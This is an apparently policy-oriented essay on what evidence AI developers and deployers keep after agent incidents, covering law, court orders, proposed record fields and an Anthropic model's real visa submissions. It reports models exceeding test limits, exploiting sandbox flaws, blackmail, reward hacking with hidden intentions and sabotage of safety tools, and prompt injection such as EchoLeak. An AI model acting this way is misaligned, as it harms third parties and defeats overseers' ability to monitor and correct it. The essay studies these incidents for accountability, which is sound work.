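The US government has asked for more evidence than the states have, but mostly hasn't required it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, offers ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and a root-cause analysis before the systems resume work.

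The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if this harms nobody outside the company. The agencies also define near misses, which the EU's definition leaves out. Losing the report probably wouldn't qualify as either, because the agent was trying to do what the user had asked and had permission to delete files.

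The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, for example through a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a web page or document that the agent reads). Investigators need the agent's full context to apply the definition, because a command to upload a customer list looks the same in a log whether the agent initiated it or followed an instruction in an email.

One of the security recommendations could make evidence harder to preserve. The agencies advise developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for a later run. But discarding a machine also deletes any logs stored only there, much as container resets erased part of the record in the OpenAI case. Developers who follow the advice need to copy the logs elsewhere before they discard the machine.

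The federal government is also developing a process for reporting incidents. Hoefer traces it to another Anthropic disclosure, that a model meant to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In October 2026, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put the defense official Emil Michael in charge of designing a way for them to do so. The standard for evidence is less advanced. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

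### The Justice Department's test

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate how companies control their AI. The guidance covers ordinary companies that use AI as well as developers. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors will examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its AI, and of what the system did. They will also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

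The Justice Department's memo on corporate use of AI creates no new legal duties and prescribes no method of keeping records. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department doesn't intend to be a "general regulator" of the technology. But prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it, so poor records could still count against the company.

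The department gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. Zero retention would be easy to defend for a tool that suggests synonyms, but much harder for the agent that Robinson imagines, which changes a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, unless the company's own harness had recorded the run.

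Good records can also help the company. Unexpected behavior by an AI system doesn't by itself create criminal liability, according to the memo, and most offenses require proof of what someone knew or intended. A transcript showing an agent ignoring a clear instruction may be the best evidence that nobody told it to break the law.

### Whether any of this reaches activations or weights

The EU logging articles and SB 53 don't require anyone to save activations. SB 53 treats weights as something to protect from theft, not as evidence to preserve. A developer could therefore comply with the reporting rules and still delete the weights of an internal version that had caused an incident, which would make it impossible to recompute the activations.

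Lawsuits may require companies to keep more. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, and a judge can penalize it for losing data that can't be replaced. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site didn't log its users' requests, so the details existed only briefly in the server's memory. A federal magistrate judge in California ruled that data in memory counts as electronically stored information and ordered the site to start preserving the request details.

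By the same reasoning, a KV cache or an activation vector could count as evidence. But the judge stressed that the ruling didn't require every litigant to save the contents of memory. It depended on how important the data was, the lack of any other source, and the site's failure to show that saving it would be too burdensome. An AI provider would have a stronger case than the site did, since it could show that activations take far more space than tokens and can usually be recomputed. An order to keep the weights, tokens and seed would be much easier to justify. A court can only order a company to save future data, because a cache that other requests have overwritten can't be recovered.

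### What companies may not keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, and to collect only what that purpose needs and keep it only as long as necessary. The possibility that data might be useful one day is a weak justification for storing a year of everyone's conversations. A company has a stronger case for storing records of an agent that can delete files or spend money, because it can point to particular failures that it couldn't investigate without them. It could reasonably keep those records longer than ordinary chats.

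The AI Act doesn't override these limits. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. When a business uses a hosted model to handle its customers' data, the provider is usually a processor, meaning it handles the data on the business's instructions and must delete or return it when the service ends. The provider would then need a separate legal basis to keep an archive for its own research into incidents.

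People can ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. If the user who lost the report threatened to sue and then asked for erasure, the provider could keep the record of that run but would struggle to justify keeping the user's other conversations. The record may also contain other people's data, such as a colleague's emails that the agent read while searching for the file, and those people may not know the record exists.

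Erasure is awkward for a hash chain, because every hash depends on the entries before it. If a company deletes an entry, nobody can check that link any more. One solution is to hash each entry separately, together with a random number sᵢ, and use only the result in the chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(sᵢ, entryᵢ))

The company stores the inner hash alongside the entry. To erase the entry, it deletes the text and the random number but keeps the inner hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Log entries are often easy to guess, so without the random number someone could hash "delete report.txt" and see whether the result matched the stored hash. The log would still show that an entry had existed, and a regulator might not accept that the remaining hash is anonymous.

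Deleting the text but keeping the activations wouldn't reliably erase what the text said, because someone with the weights could run a suspected prompt through the model and compare the activations with the saved ones. A long conversation may also reveal who wrote it even if a pseudonym replaces the name, and Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

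A court may also order a company to keep data that its users want deleted. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain copies of their articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and most of the service for developers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero retention, whose data OpenAI did not store. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

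The obligation to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue saving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. The two sides then disputed who could read the data, and the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

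The case shows that a court order can override a company's promise to delete data, but that a court can't order a company to preserve what it never stored. This gives companies a reason to choose zero retention, a choice the Justice Department now asks prosecutors to question. Keeping data under an American court order is also harder to justify under the GDPR, because its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law. A company would have to rely on another ground, such as the need to defend a legal claim.

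### Who may examine the record

An outside regulator often starts with only the model's inputs and outputs, even if the provider has kept a complete record. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that getting anything more depends on the provider's cooperation, and that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing such evidence.

EU authorities have more power than that on paper. They can demand the logs of a high-risk system and, in limited circumstances, its source code. For general-purpose models, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. "Other technical means" could plausibly include running the model and recording its activations. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. But it would examine the model as it exists at the time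 of the request, and access wouldn't recover a transcript that the developer had deleted.

Companies can keep much of this from the public. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. SB 53 also lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the redactions as far as possible and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible model for incident evidence because it lets developers keep information confidential but requires them to preserve it. SB 53 applies it to safety documents but not to transcripts.

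A full transcript may reveal trade secrets, including a provider's hidden instructions and a readable chain of thought that competitors could use to train their own models. Investigators can often examine this material on the company's premises, as METR's and Redwood's researchers did at OpenAI. The weakness there was that OpenAI had agreed to the arrangement voluntarily and controlled its terms.

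METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved. They would also search the training data to see whether similar behavior occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining the model without parts of the data to see whether the behavior disappears. No log could replace this retraining, which would be extremely expensive for a large model.

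GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying what data developers must preserve. The two recommendations depend on each other, because even an investigator with full legal powers would find nothing if the company had lawfully deleted the data. Even the EU doesn't currently require an outside investigation.

It's less clear who should investigate. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organizations, including METR and Redwood, instead of established incident-response firms. Those firms would be better at tracing an intrusion through a network, but they have less experience testing why a model attacked, so a serious investigation probably needs both kinds of organization.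 CyberScoop has also covered a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI.

Compulsory investigations could make companies more guarded about what they write down. As Hoefer points out, a candid report on what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as valuable to someone suing the company as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, likewise argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI suggests trying safe harbors, which would protect companies from some consequences if they reported early and honestly.

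In US aviation, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and the Board can't normally release cockpit recordings to the public. Victims can still sue and obtain much of the underlying evidence through the courts. The same approach could work for AI, protecting the investigators' analysis but not the transcript. A safe harbor that also covered the transcript would leave victims worse off than they are now.

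### The crash file that Tesla said it didn't have

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen when a machine's maker also holds the best record of its failure. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

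According to evidence at the trial, the car sent Tesla a file with video and other data within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. Tesla later said it didn't have the file. Years afterwards, an expert for the plaintiffs copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and recovered data showing that the car had uploaded the file. Tesla then found its copy. The company denied hiding the file and said it had made a mistake.

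In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal. The jury heard much other evidence, including how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the missing file affected it.

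The plaintiffs succeeded partly because they could get access to the car. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents stay in storage until something overwrites them. A person harmed by a hosted AI agent has no such device to examine, because the equivalent storage is in the provider's data center, where thousands of other customers' requests may overwrite it within minutes. The plaintiffs also benefited from a small piece of evidence separate from the file. A list of every record the system creates, with its hash and destination, would take very little space, and a user or deployer could keep a copy to rebut any later claim by the provider that no record existed.

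US rules require carmakers to ensure that tools for reading a car's standard event data recorder are commercially available, and federal law makes the recorder's data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Those rules didn't settle this dispute, because Tesla's file contained much more data than a standard recorder stores. AI agents have no standard recorder, and no general rule gives users the record of what an agent did on their behalf.

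### Models on users' own machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. No provider then receives the prompts, so none can save them, search them for incidents or give them to an investigator. Matias and Zhang argue that rules aimed at frontier developers will miss failures of locally run models, and that reporting duties should extend along the whole supply chain to those who build and deploy agents. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which a computer worm powered by locally run models adapted its strategy as it spread.

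The existing duties fit open-weight models poorly. Article 19 of the AI Act covers only logs under the provider's control, and a developer doesn't control logs on a user's laptop. Article 26 could apply to a company that runs an open-weight model in a high-risk system on its own servers, but the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. If the agent that deleted report.txt had been running on the user's own laptop, no law would have required the user to keep a record, and hardly any would have restricted what the user could record.

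That user could be better placed to investigate than a customer of a hosted service. The laptop holds the weights, the serving software, the harness and the folder, and no other customers' requests share the batch. If the harness saved the tokens and settings, the user could recompute the activations without anyone's permission. A hash of the weights file would identify the exact version, which matters because people often run compressed copies from many sources.

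The situation is much worse if the user caused the harm. A person who uses a local agent to attack a company can turn off logging or erase the disk, and has good reason to. The police can seize the computer with a warrant and may recover deleted files, as the expert did from the Tesla, but first they have to find out whose computer it is. The victim's logs may be the only evidence of that, and they may not identify the model or the person running it, as Hugging Face found in July.

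## What an incident record should contain

The law mostly leaves companies to decide what to record, but researchers have made more detailed proposals.

### The published proposals

Ezell and colleagues identify the possible causes of an incident, then determine what evidence would help to identify each one. They sort causes into three groups. System factors include training, the system prompt and the harness. Contextual factors include an unclear request or a broken tool. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks, misunderstands or misjudges something, or carries out a sound plan badly. The term "cognitive errors" describes behavior and doesn't assume that a model thinks like a person. In their scheme, change logs help to identify only system factors, and information about tools helps to identify only contextual factors. The chain of thought, the agent's actions and the timing of those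 actions help to identify all three.

For the lost report, a change log might show that a developer had told the agent the day before to ask users fewer questions. The output of the listing command would show whether the agent could see when each file was last modified. The chain of thought might show that the agent saw the dates and ignored them.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. The public advisories don't include the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognized the text as malicious and complied anyway.

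In a later proposal, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) focus on attacks. They drew on 23 experts to list 17 things that a report on a compromised agent should cover. They describe an incident as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning, tool calls and memory use that ends in harm, because each input and output may look normal on its own. Their list adds three things that they consider missing from Ezell and colleagues' framework: what the agent read from and wrote to memory, who delegated the task to whom, and what agents told each other. It also separates what the design allowed from what happened. For example, an agent might have had permission to use thirty tools but used only two, or its designers might have expected a person to approve each deletion but the user had turned approvals off.

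Dehghantanha and Homayoun organize the evidence by who can access it. In their hypothetical case of the assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the provider traces the behavior to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The financial firm finds that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behavior on its own, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but can't tell whether the fault was in the model or its inputs. The final report grades each claim according to this evidence.

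All three proposals recommend recording the model's inputs and outputs, its tool calls and the information it retrieved, and recommend that companies start recording before an incident happens. Pustozerova and colleagues' list omits the model version, sampling settings and seed, so an investigator with everything on it might still be unable to rerun the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's inventory includes the model version but not human approvals or the state of outside systems. Ezell and colleagues cover outside tools well but say little about memory that persists between runs.

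None of the three makes stored activations a standard part of the record. Ezell and colleagues would give investigators access to the same model version and runtime environment so that they could reconstruct the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list activations and the KV cache as possible evidence but see little hope of recovering them. It is reasonable to leave out full activations, because a provider can recompute much of this state. There is less reason to omit fingerprints, since they are so small.

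Public accounts of incidents rarely include even the basic fields. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving agents. Its analysis leaves out the privileges of the agents' tools and whether safeguards had worked, because too few sources reported them. An incident record also shouldn't be designed only for attacks. In 92 of the 487 records, an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. The registry isn't a random sample, so these figures don't show how common such failures are.

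### State outside the model

The exact tokens show what information the model was given, but not where that information came from or what happened to the model's output. To find that out, an investigator needs the state of the software, people and systems around the model.

An incident record should cover the harness first, because the harness handles everything that enters and leaves the model. Suppose the model correctly asked to delete report_v2.txt, but a bug in the harness dropped "_v2" from the name, so the harness deleted report.txt instead. The transcript would show the right command, but the wrong file would be gone. If the record included the harness's version and settings, an engineer could run the same command through the same code and find the bug.

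Many agents also keep memory files, which are notes that one run leaves for later ones. A note from last month might read, "The file without a version number is the old one." If the harness loaded this note into the context, the tokens would include it, but they wouldn't show which run wrote it or whether an attacker had planted it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving the version number of data that rarely changes and a full copy of any memory the agent can edit.

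The record should include the text of any document the agent retrieved, as the agent received it, along with the address and time of retrieval, because a web page may change an hour after the agent reads it. If the agent searched a company database, investigators may also want to know what else the search could have returned. Finding out requires a copy of the database from that day, which may be very large.

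The record should list the tools available to the agent, with the version and permissions of each. A tool's version can matter as much as the agent's decision, since "delete" might move a file to the trash in one version and erase it permanently in the next. The list should include tools the agent didn't use, because they may be evidence too. If the agent could have checked the modification dates and didn't, that points to a different problem from having no way to check them.

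Credentials show on whose authority the agent acted. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among the things to document, but a record containing working passwords and keys would attract attackers. It is safer to save the credential's ID, owner, permissions and hash. For a long random key, the hash would let two companies check whether they had seen the same key without either of them storing it. A hash gives much less protection to a short password because short passwords, like log entries, are easy to guess.

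The disk and the container hold files that the agent created, scripts it left running and settings that control which networks it can reach. If the record identifies the container's original image, the harness needs to save only later changes. Network settings should have their own entry. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests found that models had made use of various mistakes in how it had set up its isolated environments, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

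If another agent assigned the task, the mistake may have happened before the run began. A coordinating agent might have turned the user's "Delete the old report" into "Delete report.txt". The second agent would then have followed its instructions correctly, and an investigator with only its transcript would look for the fault in the wrong place.

When a person approves an agent's action, the record should include the text they saw, the options they had and how long they took to answer. A log entry that reads "approved by user" means little if the prompt was only "Allow this action?" If someone approved forty requests in a minute, the approvals are weak evidence that anyone was supervising the agent.

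Finally, investigators need the state of outside systems before and after the action. For the lost report, this is the folder listing with its dates and a copy of the deleted file. On a shopping site, it would include the contents of the cart. The state after the action often survives for a while, but the state before it is usually gone unless the harness saved it. If someone else runs the system, the harness can save only the pages and responses it received, so investigators have to get the rest from the system's owner.

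Browser agents add a problem that Pustozerova and colleagues call the semantic gap. A log might record that the agent clicked 412 pixels across and 630 down. Without a record of the page, nobody can tell whether the agent pressed "Save draft" or "Submit".

### A table of fields

The table below combines these proposals with the earlier findings on recomputation, false logs and storage. "Always" means the company keeps the field for every run, for about a year. "On alert" means the system deletes the field after about seven days unless an alert stops the deletion. "Severe" means someone collects the item, or stops its routine deletion, only after serious harm or a serious near miss, because it is large, sensitive or disruptive to obtain.

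| Field | Question it answers | Recoverable later? | When to capture | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens the model received and wrote | What did the model have to go on, and what did it write? | No | Every request | Always |
| Model and server versions, adapters, settings and seed | Which model ran, and how can someone rerun it? | Rarely | Start of run and every change | Always |
| Activation fingerprints | Does a rerun match the original? | No | During the run | Always |
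| Top token scores, one vector per tool call, and expert choices | How close was the decision, and what was the internal state? | Approximately, with the weights and tokens | During the run | On alert |
| Harness version and settings | Why did the model get this context, and what happened to its output? | Yes, if the developer keeps old versions | Start of run and every change | Always |
| Tool calls and results, with times | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Partly, from other parties' logs | Every call | Always |
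| Available tools, versions and permissions | What could the agent have done? | Partly | Start of run and every change | Always |
| Credential IDs, owners and hashes | On whose authority did it act? | Partly, from the issuer | Every use | Always |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier run affect this one? | No, once overwritten | Every read and write | Always |
| Sources and versions of retrieved documents | Where did the information come from? | Sometimes | Every retrieval | Always |
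| Copy of the whole retrieval database | What else could the search have returned? | No, once it changes | As soon as someone suspects it | Severe |
| Messages and delegation between agents | Who set the task, and did its meaning change? | Partly, from the other agents | Every message | Always |
| Approvals, with the text shown | Did a person understand and allow the action? | No | Every approval | Always |
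| Screenshots and pages the agent used | What did the agent see, and what did it click? | Rarely | Every page and click | On alert |
| Affected files or records, before and after | What changed, and can anyone undo it? | "After" often, "before" rarely | Around every risky action | On alert |
| Container image and network rules | What could the agent reach? | Yes, if the company keeps old versions | Start of run and every change | Always |
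| Changes to the container's disk | What did the agent leave behind? | No, after a reset | Before any reset | On alert |
| Core dump of the harness | Was the surrounding software in a faulty state? | No | While it is still running | Severe |
| Outside parties' logs | Does their account match? | Until they delete them | As soon as someone suspects harm | Severe |
| Alerts, reviews and decisions | Who knew what, and when? | Partly | As they happen | Always |
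| Weights and change log of each version | Can anyone rerun the model, and what was new? | No, once deleted | Every version | Always |
| Training checkpoints, tasks and transcripts | Did training cause the behavior? | No, once deleted | During training | Severe |

Most of the additional fields are short pieces of text. If each of 500 tool calls adds 1 KB, a run takes another 0.5 MB. For the service with one million runs a day, that makes

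1,000,000 × 365 × 0.5 MB ≈ 183 TB a year

Added to the 438 TB for the basic record, the total is about 621 TB.

Screenshots are the exception because they take up so much space. At 200 KB each, 500 of them take 100 MB, about 80 times as much as the original basic record. The table therefore marks them "on alert". But if the model worked from screenshots and nobody noticed the failure within seven days, investigators couldn't recompute its activations, because part of its input would be gone. A company could keep screenshots longer for agents that spend money or submit forms, much as Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for risky uses.

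An alert has to include reports from people, who reported 38.3% of incidents, rather than automated monitors, in a study of cloud services for generative AI cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and link later reports to the first one by an ID. Investigators could use the same labels for every field in the table, so nobody mistakes an estimated time for a recorded one.

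The full record and the incident report should be separate documents. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor to force it to disclose confidential information. A company can avoid this by restricting access to the full record and publishing only what readers need.

### Twenty visa applications

One of Anthropic's incidents from 2026 shows how many questions a short public account can leave unanswered. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The model used the department's public form for non-immigrant visas. The department processed none of the applications, and the official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic discovered a group of incidents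 in late September and told the department about the applications on October 8.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the model submitted incomplete visa applications after practice environments failed to load. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives only a general category for such cases, "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It considers such behavior much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September.

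The official's account shows that the applications arrived, roughly when, and that they had little effect, but not how the model got from a broken practice form to a real one. The model might have searched for the real form on its own, or the task might have included a link to it. The harness might also have been set to open the live site whenever the practice copy was unavailable, in which case the model could have thought it was still practicing. The tool calls would show which address the model requested, and the harness version and settings would show whether any software had changed that address. If software had changed it, the main fault would be in the harness.

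The record should also include the model's instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the false police tip, which came from a separate test. In that test, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. If the visa test used the same instructions, the model may have broken the rule about personal data, since visa forms consist almost entirely of it, but under different instructions it may not have broken any rule. The exact tokens would settle this, and the contents of the forms would show whether the data belonged to real people.

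The White House task force called the use of government systems "fraudulent", which normally implies an intent to deceive. The chain of thought might show whether the model knew the site was real, though the Mythos 5 case is a reason not to rely on it alone. Investigators could also resample from just before the submission, but they must use a copy of the site to avoid sending the State Department more applications. In some runs they could make the page state clearly that it was the live government site, and in others they could add a message telling the model to stop if the practice form was unavailable.

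Even "incomplete" could mean that the model pressed the final button with some answers missing, or that it filled in several pages and left. Saved pages would show which had happened, and the department's records would confirm what it received.

The 20 applications are also hard to interpret without the number of runs. If each came from a different run and the practice form failed in 40 runs, the model went to the real site in half of them. If the form failed in 20,000 runs, the model did so in 0.1% of them. All 19 of the August applications might also have come from a single run. Run IDs and a search for similar failures would distinguish these cases. The version fields would show whether the model or the harness had changed between May and August, which might explain the increase.

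Under the retention periods in the table, the screenshots and pages from all 20 applications would have expired by early September unless an alert had saved them. The fields marked "always" would still have been available and would probably answer most of these questions, except exactly what the model saw. A simple alert that froze the record whenever a test agent submitted a form to a site not on the test's list would have preserved the screenshots and pages. If that alert had also gone to a person in May, the 19 applications in August might not have happened. The record of alerts and reviews would show whether Anthropic had such a warning and missed it.

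### When the cause lies in training

A complete record might show that the practice form failed, that the model searched for another, and that it recognized the real site but continued in order to finish the task. The record still wouldn't explain why the model put finishing the task ahead of avoiding false applications to a government. That tendency may have come from training, months before the run began.

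There is good evidence that training can have such effects. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced its models' tendency to blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. A transcript of a blackmail attempt would not have contained that text. An Anthropic paper from November 2025, covered in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, studied a model trained on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. The paper linked this to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to score well without doing the task properly. Anthropic had already described milder forms of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and recklessness in reports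 on earlier models, which suggests a cause that goes beyond one unusual run.

Core dumps have a similar limit. The dump from tidy doesn't show why the programmer forgot to check for a null pointer. Engineers look for the reason in the version history. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training records, which are much harder to interpret because no line in them corresponds to a particular behavior.

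The incident record is still necessary, because it provides the test. A developer who has saved checkpoints from training can give each one the exact context from just before the visa submission and measure how often it goes on to submit. Suppose the first of 65 checkpoints does so in 1 of 50 runs and the last in 20 of 50. The checkpoints divide training into 64 intervals, and the developer can find the one where the rate rose by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range:

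log₂ 64 = 6 more checkpoints, or 300 runs

For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the 65 checkpoints would take about 9 TB of storage. The shortcut works only if the rate rises once and stays high. If it rises gradually, the developer would need to test more checkpoints and might find no single cause. Very early checkpoints may also be unable to use a browser, so the method works best for the later stages of training.

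Once the developer has found the interval, the most useful records for explaining it are probably the training tasks and the code that graded them. A grader that gave full marks for any submitted form, whichever site received it, would be a plausible cause. Transcripts from training would show whether the model had learned to look for a substitute when a page failed, and the reward for each attempt would show whether doing so had earned a higher reward. The developer could then correct the grader, repeat that part of training and see whether the rate fell.

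A change log is useful even if the developer can't repeat the training. Ezell and colleagues describe an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have caused the problem in combination. Investigators who examined the changes one at a time could have ruled out all of them. The log should therefore record which changes went into each version. It should also include the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers.

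Developers should also record whether training rewarded or penalized anything in the chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide its intentions while still cheating. An investigator who knew about such a penalty would give less weight to innocent-looking reasoning in the visa transcript.

Causes in the original training text are the hardest to confirm. Stories about evil AI may be spread over a huge number of documents, and removing any one document would probably change nothing. Researchers can estimate how much particular examples influenced an output, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that in large models these estimates are often approximate and hard to reproduce, so they can suggest a cause but not prove it. The retraining that METR has suggested would be a stronger test.

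Training records last longer than almost any other evidence, but they are the hardest for outsiders to reach. The State Department could save its logs of the visa applications, and a company that uses an agent could save the agent's transcripts, but only Anthropic could test its checkpoints or examine its graders. An outside investigator could still ask Anthropic to run the checkpoint test on a context the investigator chose, and to publish the rates without releasing the weights or the training data.
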